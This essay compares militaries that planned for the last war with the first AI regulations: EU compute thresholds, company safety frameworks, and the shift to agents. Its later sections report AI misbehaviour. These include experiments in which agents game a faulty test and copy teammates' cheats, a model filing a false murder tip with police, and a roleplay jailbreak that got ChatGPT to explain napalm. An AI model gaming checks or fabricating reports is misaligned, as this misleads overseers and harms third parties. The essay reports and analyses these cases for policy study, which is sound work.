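Radar did this. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, then head of research for the Royal Air Force (RAF), funded the first experiments in 1935 and soon afterwards took over the new Fighter Command. The radar stations reported to his headquarters, where staff compared the reports and passed them to control rooms with map tables and counters much like Ashmore's. The stations faced the sea, so once bombers crossed the coast, observers with telephones tracked them, as in 1918. These observers belonged to the Observer Corps, which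 Ashmore had helped to found in 1925.

Fighter Command therefore borrowed heavily from the last war and was expensive to build, which meets the first two of the four conditions. It succeeded in 1940 because its designers had identified and replaced the outdated part of the old system. They could find this part in peacetime because the RAF could fly aircraft towards the coast and time how long its fighters took to meet them. The RAF was also partly lucky to have enough fighters. According to Murray, Neville Chamberlain's government gave them priority largely against the advice of the RAF, which preferred bombers.

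### Fifty casualties per ton

The RAF's faith in bombers rested partly on a casualty rate drawn from the same raids. Richard Titmuss traced the figure in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official study of wartime Britain. German aircraft and airships had dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. But the night raids on London in 1917 and 1918 had caused 52 per ton, and the two daylight raids of June and July 1917 about 121. The Air Staff settled on 50 expected casualties per ton, about a third of them deaths.

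In 1924, when the air force it had in mind was the French one, the Air Staff used this figure to predict 5,000 casualties in London on the first day of a war. The expected enemy and the expected weight of bombs later changed, but the multiplier stayed. In 1937 planners assumed that Germany would attack at once and drop 600 tons a day for 60 days:

600 × 60 × 50 = 1,800,000 casualties, including 600,000 dead

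| | Bombs (tons) | Killed | Killed and injured | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raids, 1914–18 | 300 | 1,413 | 4,820 | 16 |
| Forecast of 1937, for 60 days | 36,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 | 50 |
| All attacks, 1939–45 | About 74,000 | About 60,600 | About 298,000 | 4 |

Germany dropped twice the forecast tonnage, counting flying bombs and rockets, but killed a tenth as many people in nearly six years as the planners had expected in two months. The last row includes about 150,000 slight injuries, and without them the casualty rate falls to 2 per ton. German bombs killed no civilians in Britain in the first 60 days of the war.

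The planners had taken a casualty rate from a few raids on a crowded city, some of which had caught people in the street, and applied it to a bombardment more than a hundred times heavier. Casualties grow more slowly than the number of bombs, because people take shelter or leave, and later bombs fall on ruins. The planners also assumed that German bombers would concentrate on British cities from the first day of the war, but the long campaign against London began only in September 1940, when Germany had airfields in France.

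The forecast did some good by frightening the government into providing shelters and evacuating about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, which surely saved lives. But these measures cannot explain the whole error, since even the ordinary rate for 1914–18 would have been four times too high. Fear of bombing also affected ministers' thinking in 1938, when they were deciding whether to risk war over Czechoslovakia.

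Murray thinks that armed forces prepare better when they have a particular enemy in mind, and he contrasts Fighter Command with the British and American bomber forces, which planned for war in general. The multiplier gives him some support, since planners used it for a war with France and then, unchanged, for a war with Germany. But Dowding could also learn from a peacetime exercise that his fighters were late, and nobody could learn that way how many Londoners a ton of bombs would kill.

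### The Bar-Lev Line

Israel captured the Sinai desert from Egypt in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Its air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground, and its tanks then drove to the Suez Canal. From 1968 Israel built about 30 small forts along the east bank, behind a sand rampart that reached 20 metres or more in places, and strengthened them while Egyptian artillery shelled the canal in 1969 and 1970. People called the forts the Bar-Lev Line, after the chief of staff, Chaim Bar-Lev. Two other generals, Ariel Sharon and Israel Tal, opposed the scheme and wanted tanks to patrol the canal, with a mobile force further back.

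The forts could not stop an army, and nobody intended them to. They were there to observe, shelter their crews from shelling and delay a crossing until stronger forces arrived. The defence of the canal depended on several beliefs:

- Israeli intelligence would give about two days' warning, enough to begin calling up reservists.
- Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israel's airfields.
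- Egyptian engineers would need a day or more to get tanks through the rampart.
- Meanwhile the Israeli air force and a few hundred tanks would break up any crossing.

The second and fourth came largely from 1967. The Egyptians had studied that war too, and planned an attack that did not require them to win in the air. They would cross the canal, advance only a few miles and stay under cover of anti-aircraft missiles on their own bank.

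The Egyptians attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. The Israelis had received firm warning only that morning and expected the attack at dusk. About 450 Israeli soldiers, many of them reservists with little combat experience, held about 16 of the forts. While about 2,000 Egyptian guns fired, infantry paddled across the canal in rubber boats, mostly between the forts, and climbed the rampart with rope ladders. They carried portable anti-tank missiles and rocket launchers so they could fight tanks before any of their own had crossed. Engineers then washed away the sand with high-pressure water pumps, and by late evening they had cut dozens of gaps and laid the first bridges. Egypt had feared thousands of deaths in the crossing but lost fewer than 300 men that day.

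Israeli tanks hurried to the canal in small groups, with hardly any infantry or artillery, and the missile teams were waiting for them. Within about a day, two-thirds of the tanks were out of action. Aircraft that came to help came under fire from anti-aircraft missiles. Israel had favored tanks over infantry carriers and artillery in its purchases because tanks had done so well in 1967, and it could not correct the imbalance in the middle of a war.

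This case fits the charge of planning for the previous war better than the Maginot Line does. Israel took its model from 1967, spent heavily on it and suffered badly when Egypt found ways round it. But part of the failure was ordinary bad intelligence. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, reported in 1974 that intelligence chiefs had clung to their belief about Egyptian aircraft and explained away the signs of attack. An earlier call-up would have put many more men and tanks near the canal, but the tank crews still would not have known what to do about the missiles.

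### The Gaza barrier

In the summer of 2014 Israel fought Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, for seven weeks. Hamas fighters came out of tunnels on the Israeli side of the border and killed soldiers. The army found 32 tunnels, 14 of which crossed the border. In 2017 Israel's state comptroller criticised the government and the army for preparing so badly for this threat, and Israel began building a new barrier the same year.

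Israel finished its 65-kilometre barrier along the Gaza border in December 2021, at a cost of about 3.5 billion shekels, or just over a billion dollars. An underground concrete wall with sensors blocked tunnels, and above it stood a steel fence about 6 metres high, with cameras, radar and remote-controlled machine guns. The defence minister, Benny Gantz, called the barrier an iron wall between Hamas and the people of southern Israel.

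On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fired a barrage of rockets while its small drones dropped explosives on the cameras, communications masts and remote-controlled guns along the fence. Fighters blew holes in the fence, bulldozers widened them, and a few men flew over on powered paragliders. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. As far as is known, none of them came through a tunnel under the barrier, so the underground wall seems to have worked.

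The Israeli army published the results of its own inquiries in February 2025. It had expected, at worst, a ground attack from up to eight points on the border. Hamas used more than 60 routes, and about 5,000 people crossed in three waves. The division guarding the border could not function for hours. The army also admitted that it had misread Hamas, which it thought was deterred and more interested in improving Gaza's economy than in fighting. More than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a very similar assault and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In November 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman found several of the army's inquiries inadequate and treated the handling of this plan as one of the main failures.

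The barrier meets the first three of the four conditions easily, and the last only in part. Its builders also put up a large fence full of equipment on the surface, but a fence only delays people, and there were too few soldiers behind it to use the delay. The barrier is partly to blame for that, because confidence in it made a thin garrison look safe. But the commanders believed that Hamas did not want a war, so they would probably have kept few troops there anyway. They had sent some to the West Bank a few days earlier. Like Gamelin in 1940, they lacked a reserve in the right place, and that mistake did not come from preparing for the tunnels of 2014.

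### Howard on getting it right quickly

On 3 October 1973, three days before the Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal, Michael Howard gave a lecture in London called *Military Science in an Age of Peace*. He told his audience he was tempted to say that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on, they had got it wrong, and that this did not matter. What mattered was the ability "to get it right quickly when the moment arrives".

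Howard compared peacetime planners to sailors in fog, who work out their position from the last point they saw clearly. That point is the last war, and the error grows with every year of peace. Sometimes a small war elsewhere gives them another sighting, but it may be misleading, as the French found with Manchuria. Since the enemy is in the same fog, both armies will probably start the war with mistaken ideas, and the one that corrects them sooner has the advantage. Murray cites another of Howard's comparisons, with a surgeon who stops operating for twenty or thirty years, practises on rubber dummies and then goes back to real patients. Howard still thought peacetime study should keep doctrine from being too badly wrong.

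Howard did not expect the past to supply ready-made corrections. Heuser, Martin and colleagues, in *Roundtable*, recall his view that lessons are taught by historians, some more wisely than others, and not by history itself. Murray's rule, which is close to Howard's, is that a military should be less wrong than the enemy at the start and then adapt faster.

In 1976 the American army issued a doctrine called Active Defense, with calculations based partly on the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. *Lessons from the Past*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, describes how a small group of officers wrote it with little consultation and concentrated on the first battle against a Soviet attack in Germany. Critics called it mechanical. Its revisers then concluded from a study of Soviet writing that winning a series of such battles would not be enough, because Soviet forces would certainly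 break through somewhere. The army replaced the doctrine in 1982 and revised the new one in 1986.

These revisions show that an army can correct itself without a war. The army also began to hold exercises in which the opposing side could win, and afterwards officers discussed frankly what had gone wrong. Such exercises are probably as close as peacetime training can get to the habit Howard wanted. *Lessons from the Past* argues that doctrine need only be "right enough", but the Soviet attack never came, so nobody knows whether the doctrine of 1986 met that standard.

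### How long correction takes

The First World War is the best evidence for Howard's argument. All the armies on the western front began with ideas that only partly fitted the fighting. Philpott and Boff (2019) argue in *Introduction* that the French, German and British armies then adapted quickly and appropriately to the problems they faced, each in its own way. The trenches also changed, from hasty single lines in 1914 to deep networks of strongpoints by 1918. Philpott and Boff reject the picture of stupid generals who learned nothing, and think Porch was hurried in his early verdict that the French army fought bravely but unintelligently.

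Their account also exposes a weakness in the argument. Each side kept finding answers to the other's improvements, so rapid learning prolonged the stalemate instead of ending it. Learning was also uneven. On 1 July 1916, the British army had the worst day in its history, but one of its corps, at one end of the front, succeeded, as did the French beside it. A great many men also died in the experiments. An army can take several years to correct its doctrine only if it has that much time and can replace its dead.

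Other armies had much less time:

| Case | When the error became plain | Main correction | What the enemy could reach first |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1914 | 20–23 August | The Marne, from 5 September | The approaches to Paris |
| Israel, 1973 | 6–8 October | Crossing the canal, night of 15 October | A strip of desert |
| France, 1940 | 13–15 May | New defence on the Somme, by 5 June | The Channel, on 20 May |
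| Israel, 2023 | Morning of 7 October | Control of the border area, about 10 October | Villages within 2 kilometres of the fence |

In 1973 Israel did largely what Howard recommended. After a disastrous counterattack on 8 October, its commanders stopped sending tanks forward alone and used artillery and infantry against the missile teams. A week later they crossed the canal, and by the ceasefire they had surrounded an Egyptian army. But Israel could withstand nine bad days because more than a hundred kilometres of desert lay between it and the canal. In 2023 the army needed only about three days to recover the border, but most of the victims died on the first day.

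So how quickly an army can correct its plans matters mainly relative to how quickly its enemy can do damage. If an enemy can do lasting harm in a morning, peacetime plans have to be nearly right, and Howard's remark that the errors do not matter is dangerous advice. His warning about doctrine that is too badly wrong matters much more in such cases.

France in 1940 is a harder test, because its army had been one of the best at learning in 1914–18. By the mid-1930s it had lost much of that habit. Murray writes that Gamelin required officers to get the high command's approval for their articles and books, and quotes Beaufre's recollection that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940". Discouraging argument in peacetime likely made the army slower to notice its mistakes in war.

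Yet it did correct some of them. After Weygand took over on 19 May, he gave up the continuous front. He told his troops on the Somme to fortify villages and woods in depth, with guns facing in every direction, and to hold on even if tanks drove past. When the Germans attacked on 5 June, they lost many tanks to these positions, which held up parts of their advance for two or three days. But the French had needed about three weeks to find this better way to fight, and by then they had lost their best divisions in Belgium and had fewer than half as many divisions as the Germans.

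## 2021 to 2024: what the first rules for advanced AI assumed

The French and German manuals of 1921 record what each army expected from the next war. The first rules for advanced AI also show which systems their drafters had in mind and what they feared from those systems. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers negotiated from 2021 to 2024, an American executive order of October 2023, and the safety frameworks that three AI companies published in 2023 and 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and all three companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The Act is still law, though the EU has amended it.

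### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Like product safety law, it based a company's duties on the "intended purpose" of its system. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the European Parliament's summary of the draft, gives examples. Software that scored exams or checked travel documents at a border would count as high-risk, and its makers would have to document it, use suitable data and let people oversee it. A spam filter would face no new duties. The draft banned a few uses, such as "social scoring" of citizens by governments.

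The Commission limited its list of high-risk uses to those whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". This is a reasonable approach because it spares harmless software, but it ties the list to recent experience. The Commission seems to have seen this problem, since it kept the power to add new uses within certain areas and tried to define AI in a way that would still apply as the technology changed.

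The draft had more trouble with systems that have no particular purpose. A language model that can mark an exam can also write a poem or a computer program, and its maker need not intend any of these. OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-3, in 2020. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* explains that the public knew little about general-purpose models when the Commission wrote its draft, which did not mention them. The first calls to regulate them came that August. The member states then took up the question in the Council of the EU, and the European Parliament followed:

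| Date | Step | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's draft | No provisions |
| 29 November 2021 | Council text under Slovenia | Outside the law, unless part of a high-risk application |
| 13 May 2022 | Council text under France | Inside the law if they might serve a high-risk use |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow |
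| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for makers of "foundation models" |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Extra duties for the most capable models |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication | Duties to apply from 2 August 2025 |

The two early Council texts drew opposite conclusions from the fact that general-purpose AI systems have many possible uses. The Slovenian presidency reasoned that such a system had no intended purpose, so releasing one should not trigger any duties (quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). The French presidency argued that because these systems could end up inside so many products, their makers should help the companies that built on them obey the law (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022).

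European governments had therefore started to regulate general-purpose AI half a year before ChatGPT was released. But their plans were modest. Under the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), which ministers adopted six days after the release, the Commission would decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to these systems. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity surprised EU legislators that year. In June, Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models assess risks and register their models before release. Several governments resisted parts of Parliament's text, and the last round of talks ran for 36 hours.

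Leicht describes the rules for general-purpose models as a last-minute addition. That description fits the strictest duties and the compute threshold, which the negotiators settled in the final weeks of 2023, but it fits the idea of covering such models less well, because the governments had been discussing it for two years.

Under the final Act, every maker of a general-purpose model must supply some documentation. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds duties for makers of models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, which includes trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

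### Counting operations

The negotiators chose a compute threshold to decide which models belonged in the stricter group. Under such a threshold, legal duties apply to a model once its training compute passes a set number. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. This gives a common approximation:

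training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the United States at 10^26, so this model falls between the two. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much text passes the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

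The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, also describes a method based on hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they take about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An official who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check the company's figure this way. The formula is harder to apply to more complicated models, such as those that use only some of their parameters for each token.

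President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used its threshold to collect information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) explains that the threshold, 10^26 operations, was more than any developer had used so far. A company planning a larger training run had to tell the federal government about it, explain how it would guard the model against theft, and hand over the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. It was unclear what officials could do if a report alarmed them, because no existing law gave them a power designed to stop a release.

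In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable, but its maker can argue that it is not. Some experts thought the threshold was too high. The day after the political agreement, Hacker (2023), a law professor, believed that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models had passed it.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators wanted a measure they could apply before a model existed. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, but a company has to reserve the chips months ahead, so it knows early that the model will pass the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the Act, gives this reason. The company must notify the EU within two weeks of knowing.

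Training compute also seemed to predict what a model could do. Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as it gets more data and computation, a pattern known as "scaling laws". Caputo adds that chips and electricity are scarce and fairly easy to track. A high threshold also affected only a few rich companies, not small firms or university laboratories. Anderljung and Korinek expected that the most advanced models would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

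Hardly anyone thought the measure was exact. Anderljung and Korinek, who supported it, called compute a proxy for capability, which was itself only a proxy for risk. They also cited an estimate that the compute behind notable AI systems was growing 4.2 times a year. At that rate it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 19 months. It was therefore foreseeable in 2023 that a fixed threshold would soon cover many models besides the most advanced ones. This would be a nuisance for their makers, but it would not by itself let a dangerous model escape the rules. A model that became dangerous with less training compute would be a more serious problem, because it could fall below the threshold.

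### The first company frameworks

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. Over the following ten months, three developers published detailed frameworks for deciding when a model needed stronger safeguards:

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework (beta) | Frontier Safety Framework |
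| Dangers | Catastrophic misuse, autonomy | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomy, AI research |
| Levels | AI Safety Levels, from 1 upwards | Low, medium, high, critical | "Critical capability levels" for each danger |
| Test again when compute grows | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| Main promise | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Release only at medium or below | Choose safeguards when a model nears a level |

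The compute in the fourth row is "effective" compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months, in case someone found a better way to use an existing model.

The frameworks depended on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's third level, for example, applied to models that made catastrophic misuse much more likely than search engines or textbooks did. In a hypothetical test of this, forty volunteers without scientific training each write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, half with a search engine and half with both a search engine and the model. If experts accept two plans from the first group and nine from the second, the model has given beginners a good deal of help, and the company has to apply the safeguards for that level. These might include stricter security to stop thieves copying the model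 and filters that block dangerous questions.

Anthropic based its levels on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to define its fourth level before any of its models reached the third. The companies were honest about how much they still had to work out, as Seeckt's committees had been when they asked which problems nobody had solved. But the companies set their own levels, ran most of their own tests and could change the rules whenever they liked.

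### Four assumptions

The law, the order and the frameworks overlapped in what they took for granted:

1. Capability comes from larger training runs. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP. The American order also used training compute, and the companies scheduled tests by its growth.
2. Risk begins at public release. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* has the duties for general-purpose models apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".
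3. The main danger is a person misusing a chatbot. Three of OpenAI's four categories were mostly about people using a model to attack, build weapons or manipulate others, and Anthropic compared its models with search engines.
4. Developers can test a model alone and before use. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

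Caputo considers the belief in larger training runs the central weakness, and finds it in nearly every major regulation then in force or in draft. The Act explains its threshold more cautiously. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, given the state of the art when the law took effect. The training compute count includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the production of artificial training data. It stops when the model goes into use, so it leaves out inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on an answer.

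The assumption about public release appears mainly in the EU's rules. The American order required companies to report planned or ongoing training runs, and the company frameworks called for tests during training. Even the EU text is mixed on this point. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes a clause that exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market. Recital 97 also exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

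Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that made them. Pistillo thinks it mostly does, except where a company develops and uses a model purely for scientific research. The question already mattered when negotiators were writing the law, because OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023.

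Misuse was the main concern but not the only one. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models. The American order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could evade human oversight by deception, and all three companies planned to test for autonomy. These dangers were known in 2023, but the drafters had much less evidence about them than about chatbots, whose users were already finding ways round the safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of a user who got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story.

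The belief in testing before use was already doubtful in January 2024. Anderljung and Korinek point out that researchers had GPT-3 for nine months before they discovered that it gave better answers when asked to think step by step. Even careful testing in the first month would have missed this. Recital 111 says that people may understand a model's abilities better once it is on the market, so the Act requires developers to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life. Its duties still centre on the model, though. Caputo thinks "model" was a reasonable choice of word at the time but became a problem as danger increasingly came from "systems" and "agents", which combine a model with tools and other software.

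### Powers to correct the rules

Some provisions would still work if these assumptions failed. A company can report a serious incident or protect its model from theft regardless of what made the model capable. The Commission can also place a model in the stricter group when its training compute is below the threshold, based on factors such as its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Caputo doubts that officials will use this power much, because they have limited staff and the compute threshold gives them a clear list of models to watch.

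The lawmakers also expected the threshold to become outdated. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council can object. Biden's order similarly directed the Commerce Department to replace the order's thresholds with better definitions, but Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

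These powers make the threshold much easier to correct than a fort or an officer's training, but only if someone uses them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

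## 2025 and 2026: which assumptions about AI changed, and what the rules did

The EU's compute threshold did not change, but developers found other ways to make their models more capable. In September 2024, two months after the EU published its Act, OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem in writing before it answered. Other companies soon had similar models and built agents on them that could carry out multi-step tasks. These developments weakened all four assumptions behind the first rules. Many safety researchers also began to assume that people could monitor these models by reading their reasoning.

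### Better models without bigger training runs

Much of the ability of models like o1 comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a problem. For example, a model might write a hundred solutions to an algebra problem. If a program finds that twelve have the right answer, training makes the steps in those twelve more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other kinds of work might not have seen the same gain.

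Reinforcement learning can also be cheap compared with the earlier stage, when the model learns from ordinary text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then gives the model a million problems and lets it make a hundred attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt:

| Stage | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
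| Writing the attempts | 1 trillion | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| Learning from the attempts | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 9.8 × 10^24 |

The second and third stages might take the model from mediocre to very good at mathematics, but they add only 9 per cent to the count, and the model stays just below the European threshold.

Something like this had already happened by January 2025. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to V3 and released the result as R1, which did about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Even if the extra training had doubled the total, R1 would have remained below the threshold.

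Inference compute makes the count even less informative. The 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. Even the longer answer uses only about a billionth as much computation as training did. It is often much better than the short one, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. The model's capability therefore depends partly on how much computation its users will pay for, which nobody can count before release.

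Caputo anticipated most of this in early 2025. At the time, the leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest big training runs and short of good text to train on. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens. Caputo argued that if companies could no longer progress by training on more text, training compute would lose the advantages that had made regulators choose it. Many more companies might catch up with the leaders, too many for a small office in Brussels to follow. American limits on selling advanced chips to China would also matter less. Caputo thought officials would have to stretch the Act's phrase about the computation "used for training" quite far to cover the new reasoning models.

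The European Commission did much of that stretching in July 2025, when it published guidelines for makers of general-purpose models. The guidelines count computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would include all three rows of the table above, but they still leave out inference compute. They also leave a gap when one company improves another's model, because the improving company normally takes on a maker's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did. In the example, a company that bought the basic model and added the reinforcement learning would use less than a tenth.

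Another reply to Caputo is that regulators should use the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). But no one is required to examine closely a model that the filter misses.

Caputo also allowed that scale might become important again in another form, since long reasoning needs many chips and companies can use computation to produce training data. This seems closer to what happened. In June 2026 the American government asked for early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. In connection with this request, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the same three companies that had published the first safety frameworks. The compute threshold therefore still identifies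 the biggest developers fairly well, but it is a much poorer guide to which of their models, or which smaller company's model, could do serious harm.

### From chatbots to agents

The first rules mostly dealt with people asking a chatbot for something dangerous. An agent can do harm by its own actions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it works without supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, which it calls the model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually succeeds on tasks that take a person ten minutes, but seldom on those that take two days.

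The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months, as METR (2026) noted in a January update.

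The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In January METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

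A more serious objection is that real work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from test scores with what OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. The projections gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because employees can give a model a task that is impossible as stated. Naam discusses this objection.

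METR also found models weaker at work that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. But the newest models came out "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

Naam's objection matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will replace researchers, but less for safety rules, because an unreliable agent can still be dangerous. An agent that fails at one task in five may do more damage than one that succeeds, if it can send messages and change files while failing.

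The newer rules take some account of this. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. It names four main risks: biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which covers systems that people can no longer direct or shut down. California's law of September 2025 also includes a model evading its developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk.

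### Testing agents one at a time

Developers usually test a model by itself, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents that tested whether cheating spreads in such teams.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with several tests, one of them faulty. For example, a test for a list-sorting program might expect the wrong order for one particular list. Correct code would fail that test, and the only way to pass would be to write code that recognises the list and deliberately returns the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

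When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33 per cent cheated. A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests was accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that did not read it.

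Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that was nearly always labelled "rejected". Even a rejected cheat showed them a method that passed the test.

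Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12 per cent.

The size of these effects may not generalize, because most of the figures come from a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a broken test, and Vaid planted most of the first cheats. The habit did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, although another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude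 model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model.

Whatever the exact percentages, the result that matters for safety rules is that a model that behaved well alone behaved badly among other agents, even with the same rule. A developer who tested only single agents would have recorded 7 per cent and missed the behaviour in groups. Vaid recommends that tests of leading models let agents see one another's graded work. The EU's code mentions ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying them and monitoring for incidents, but only as examples of safeguards a company might choose.

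### Harm before release

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area". The site's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later.

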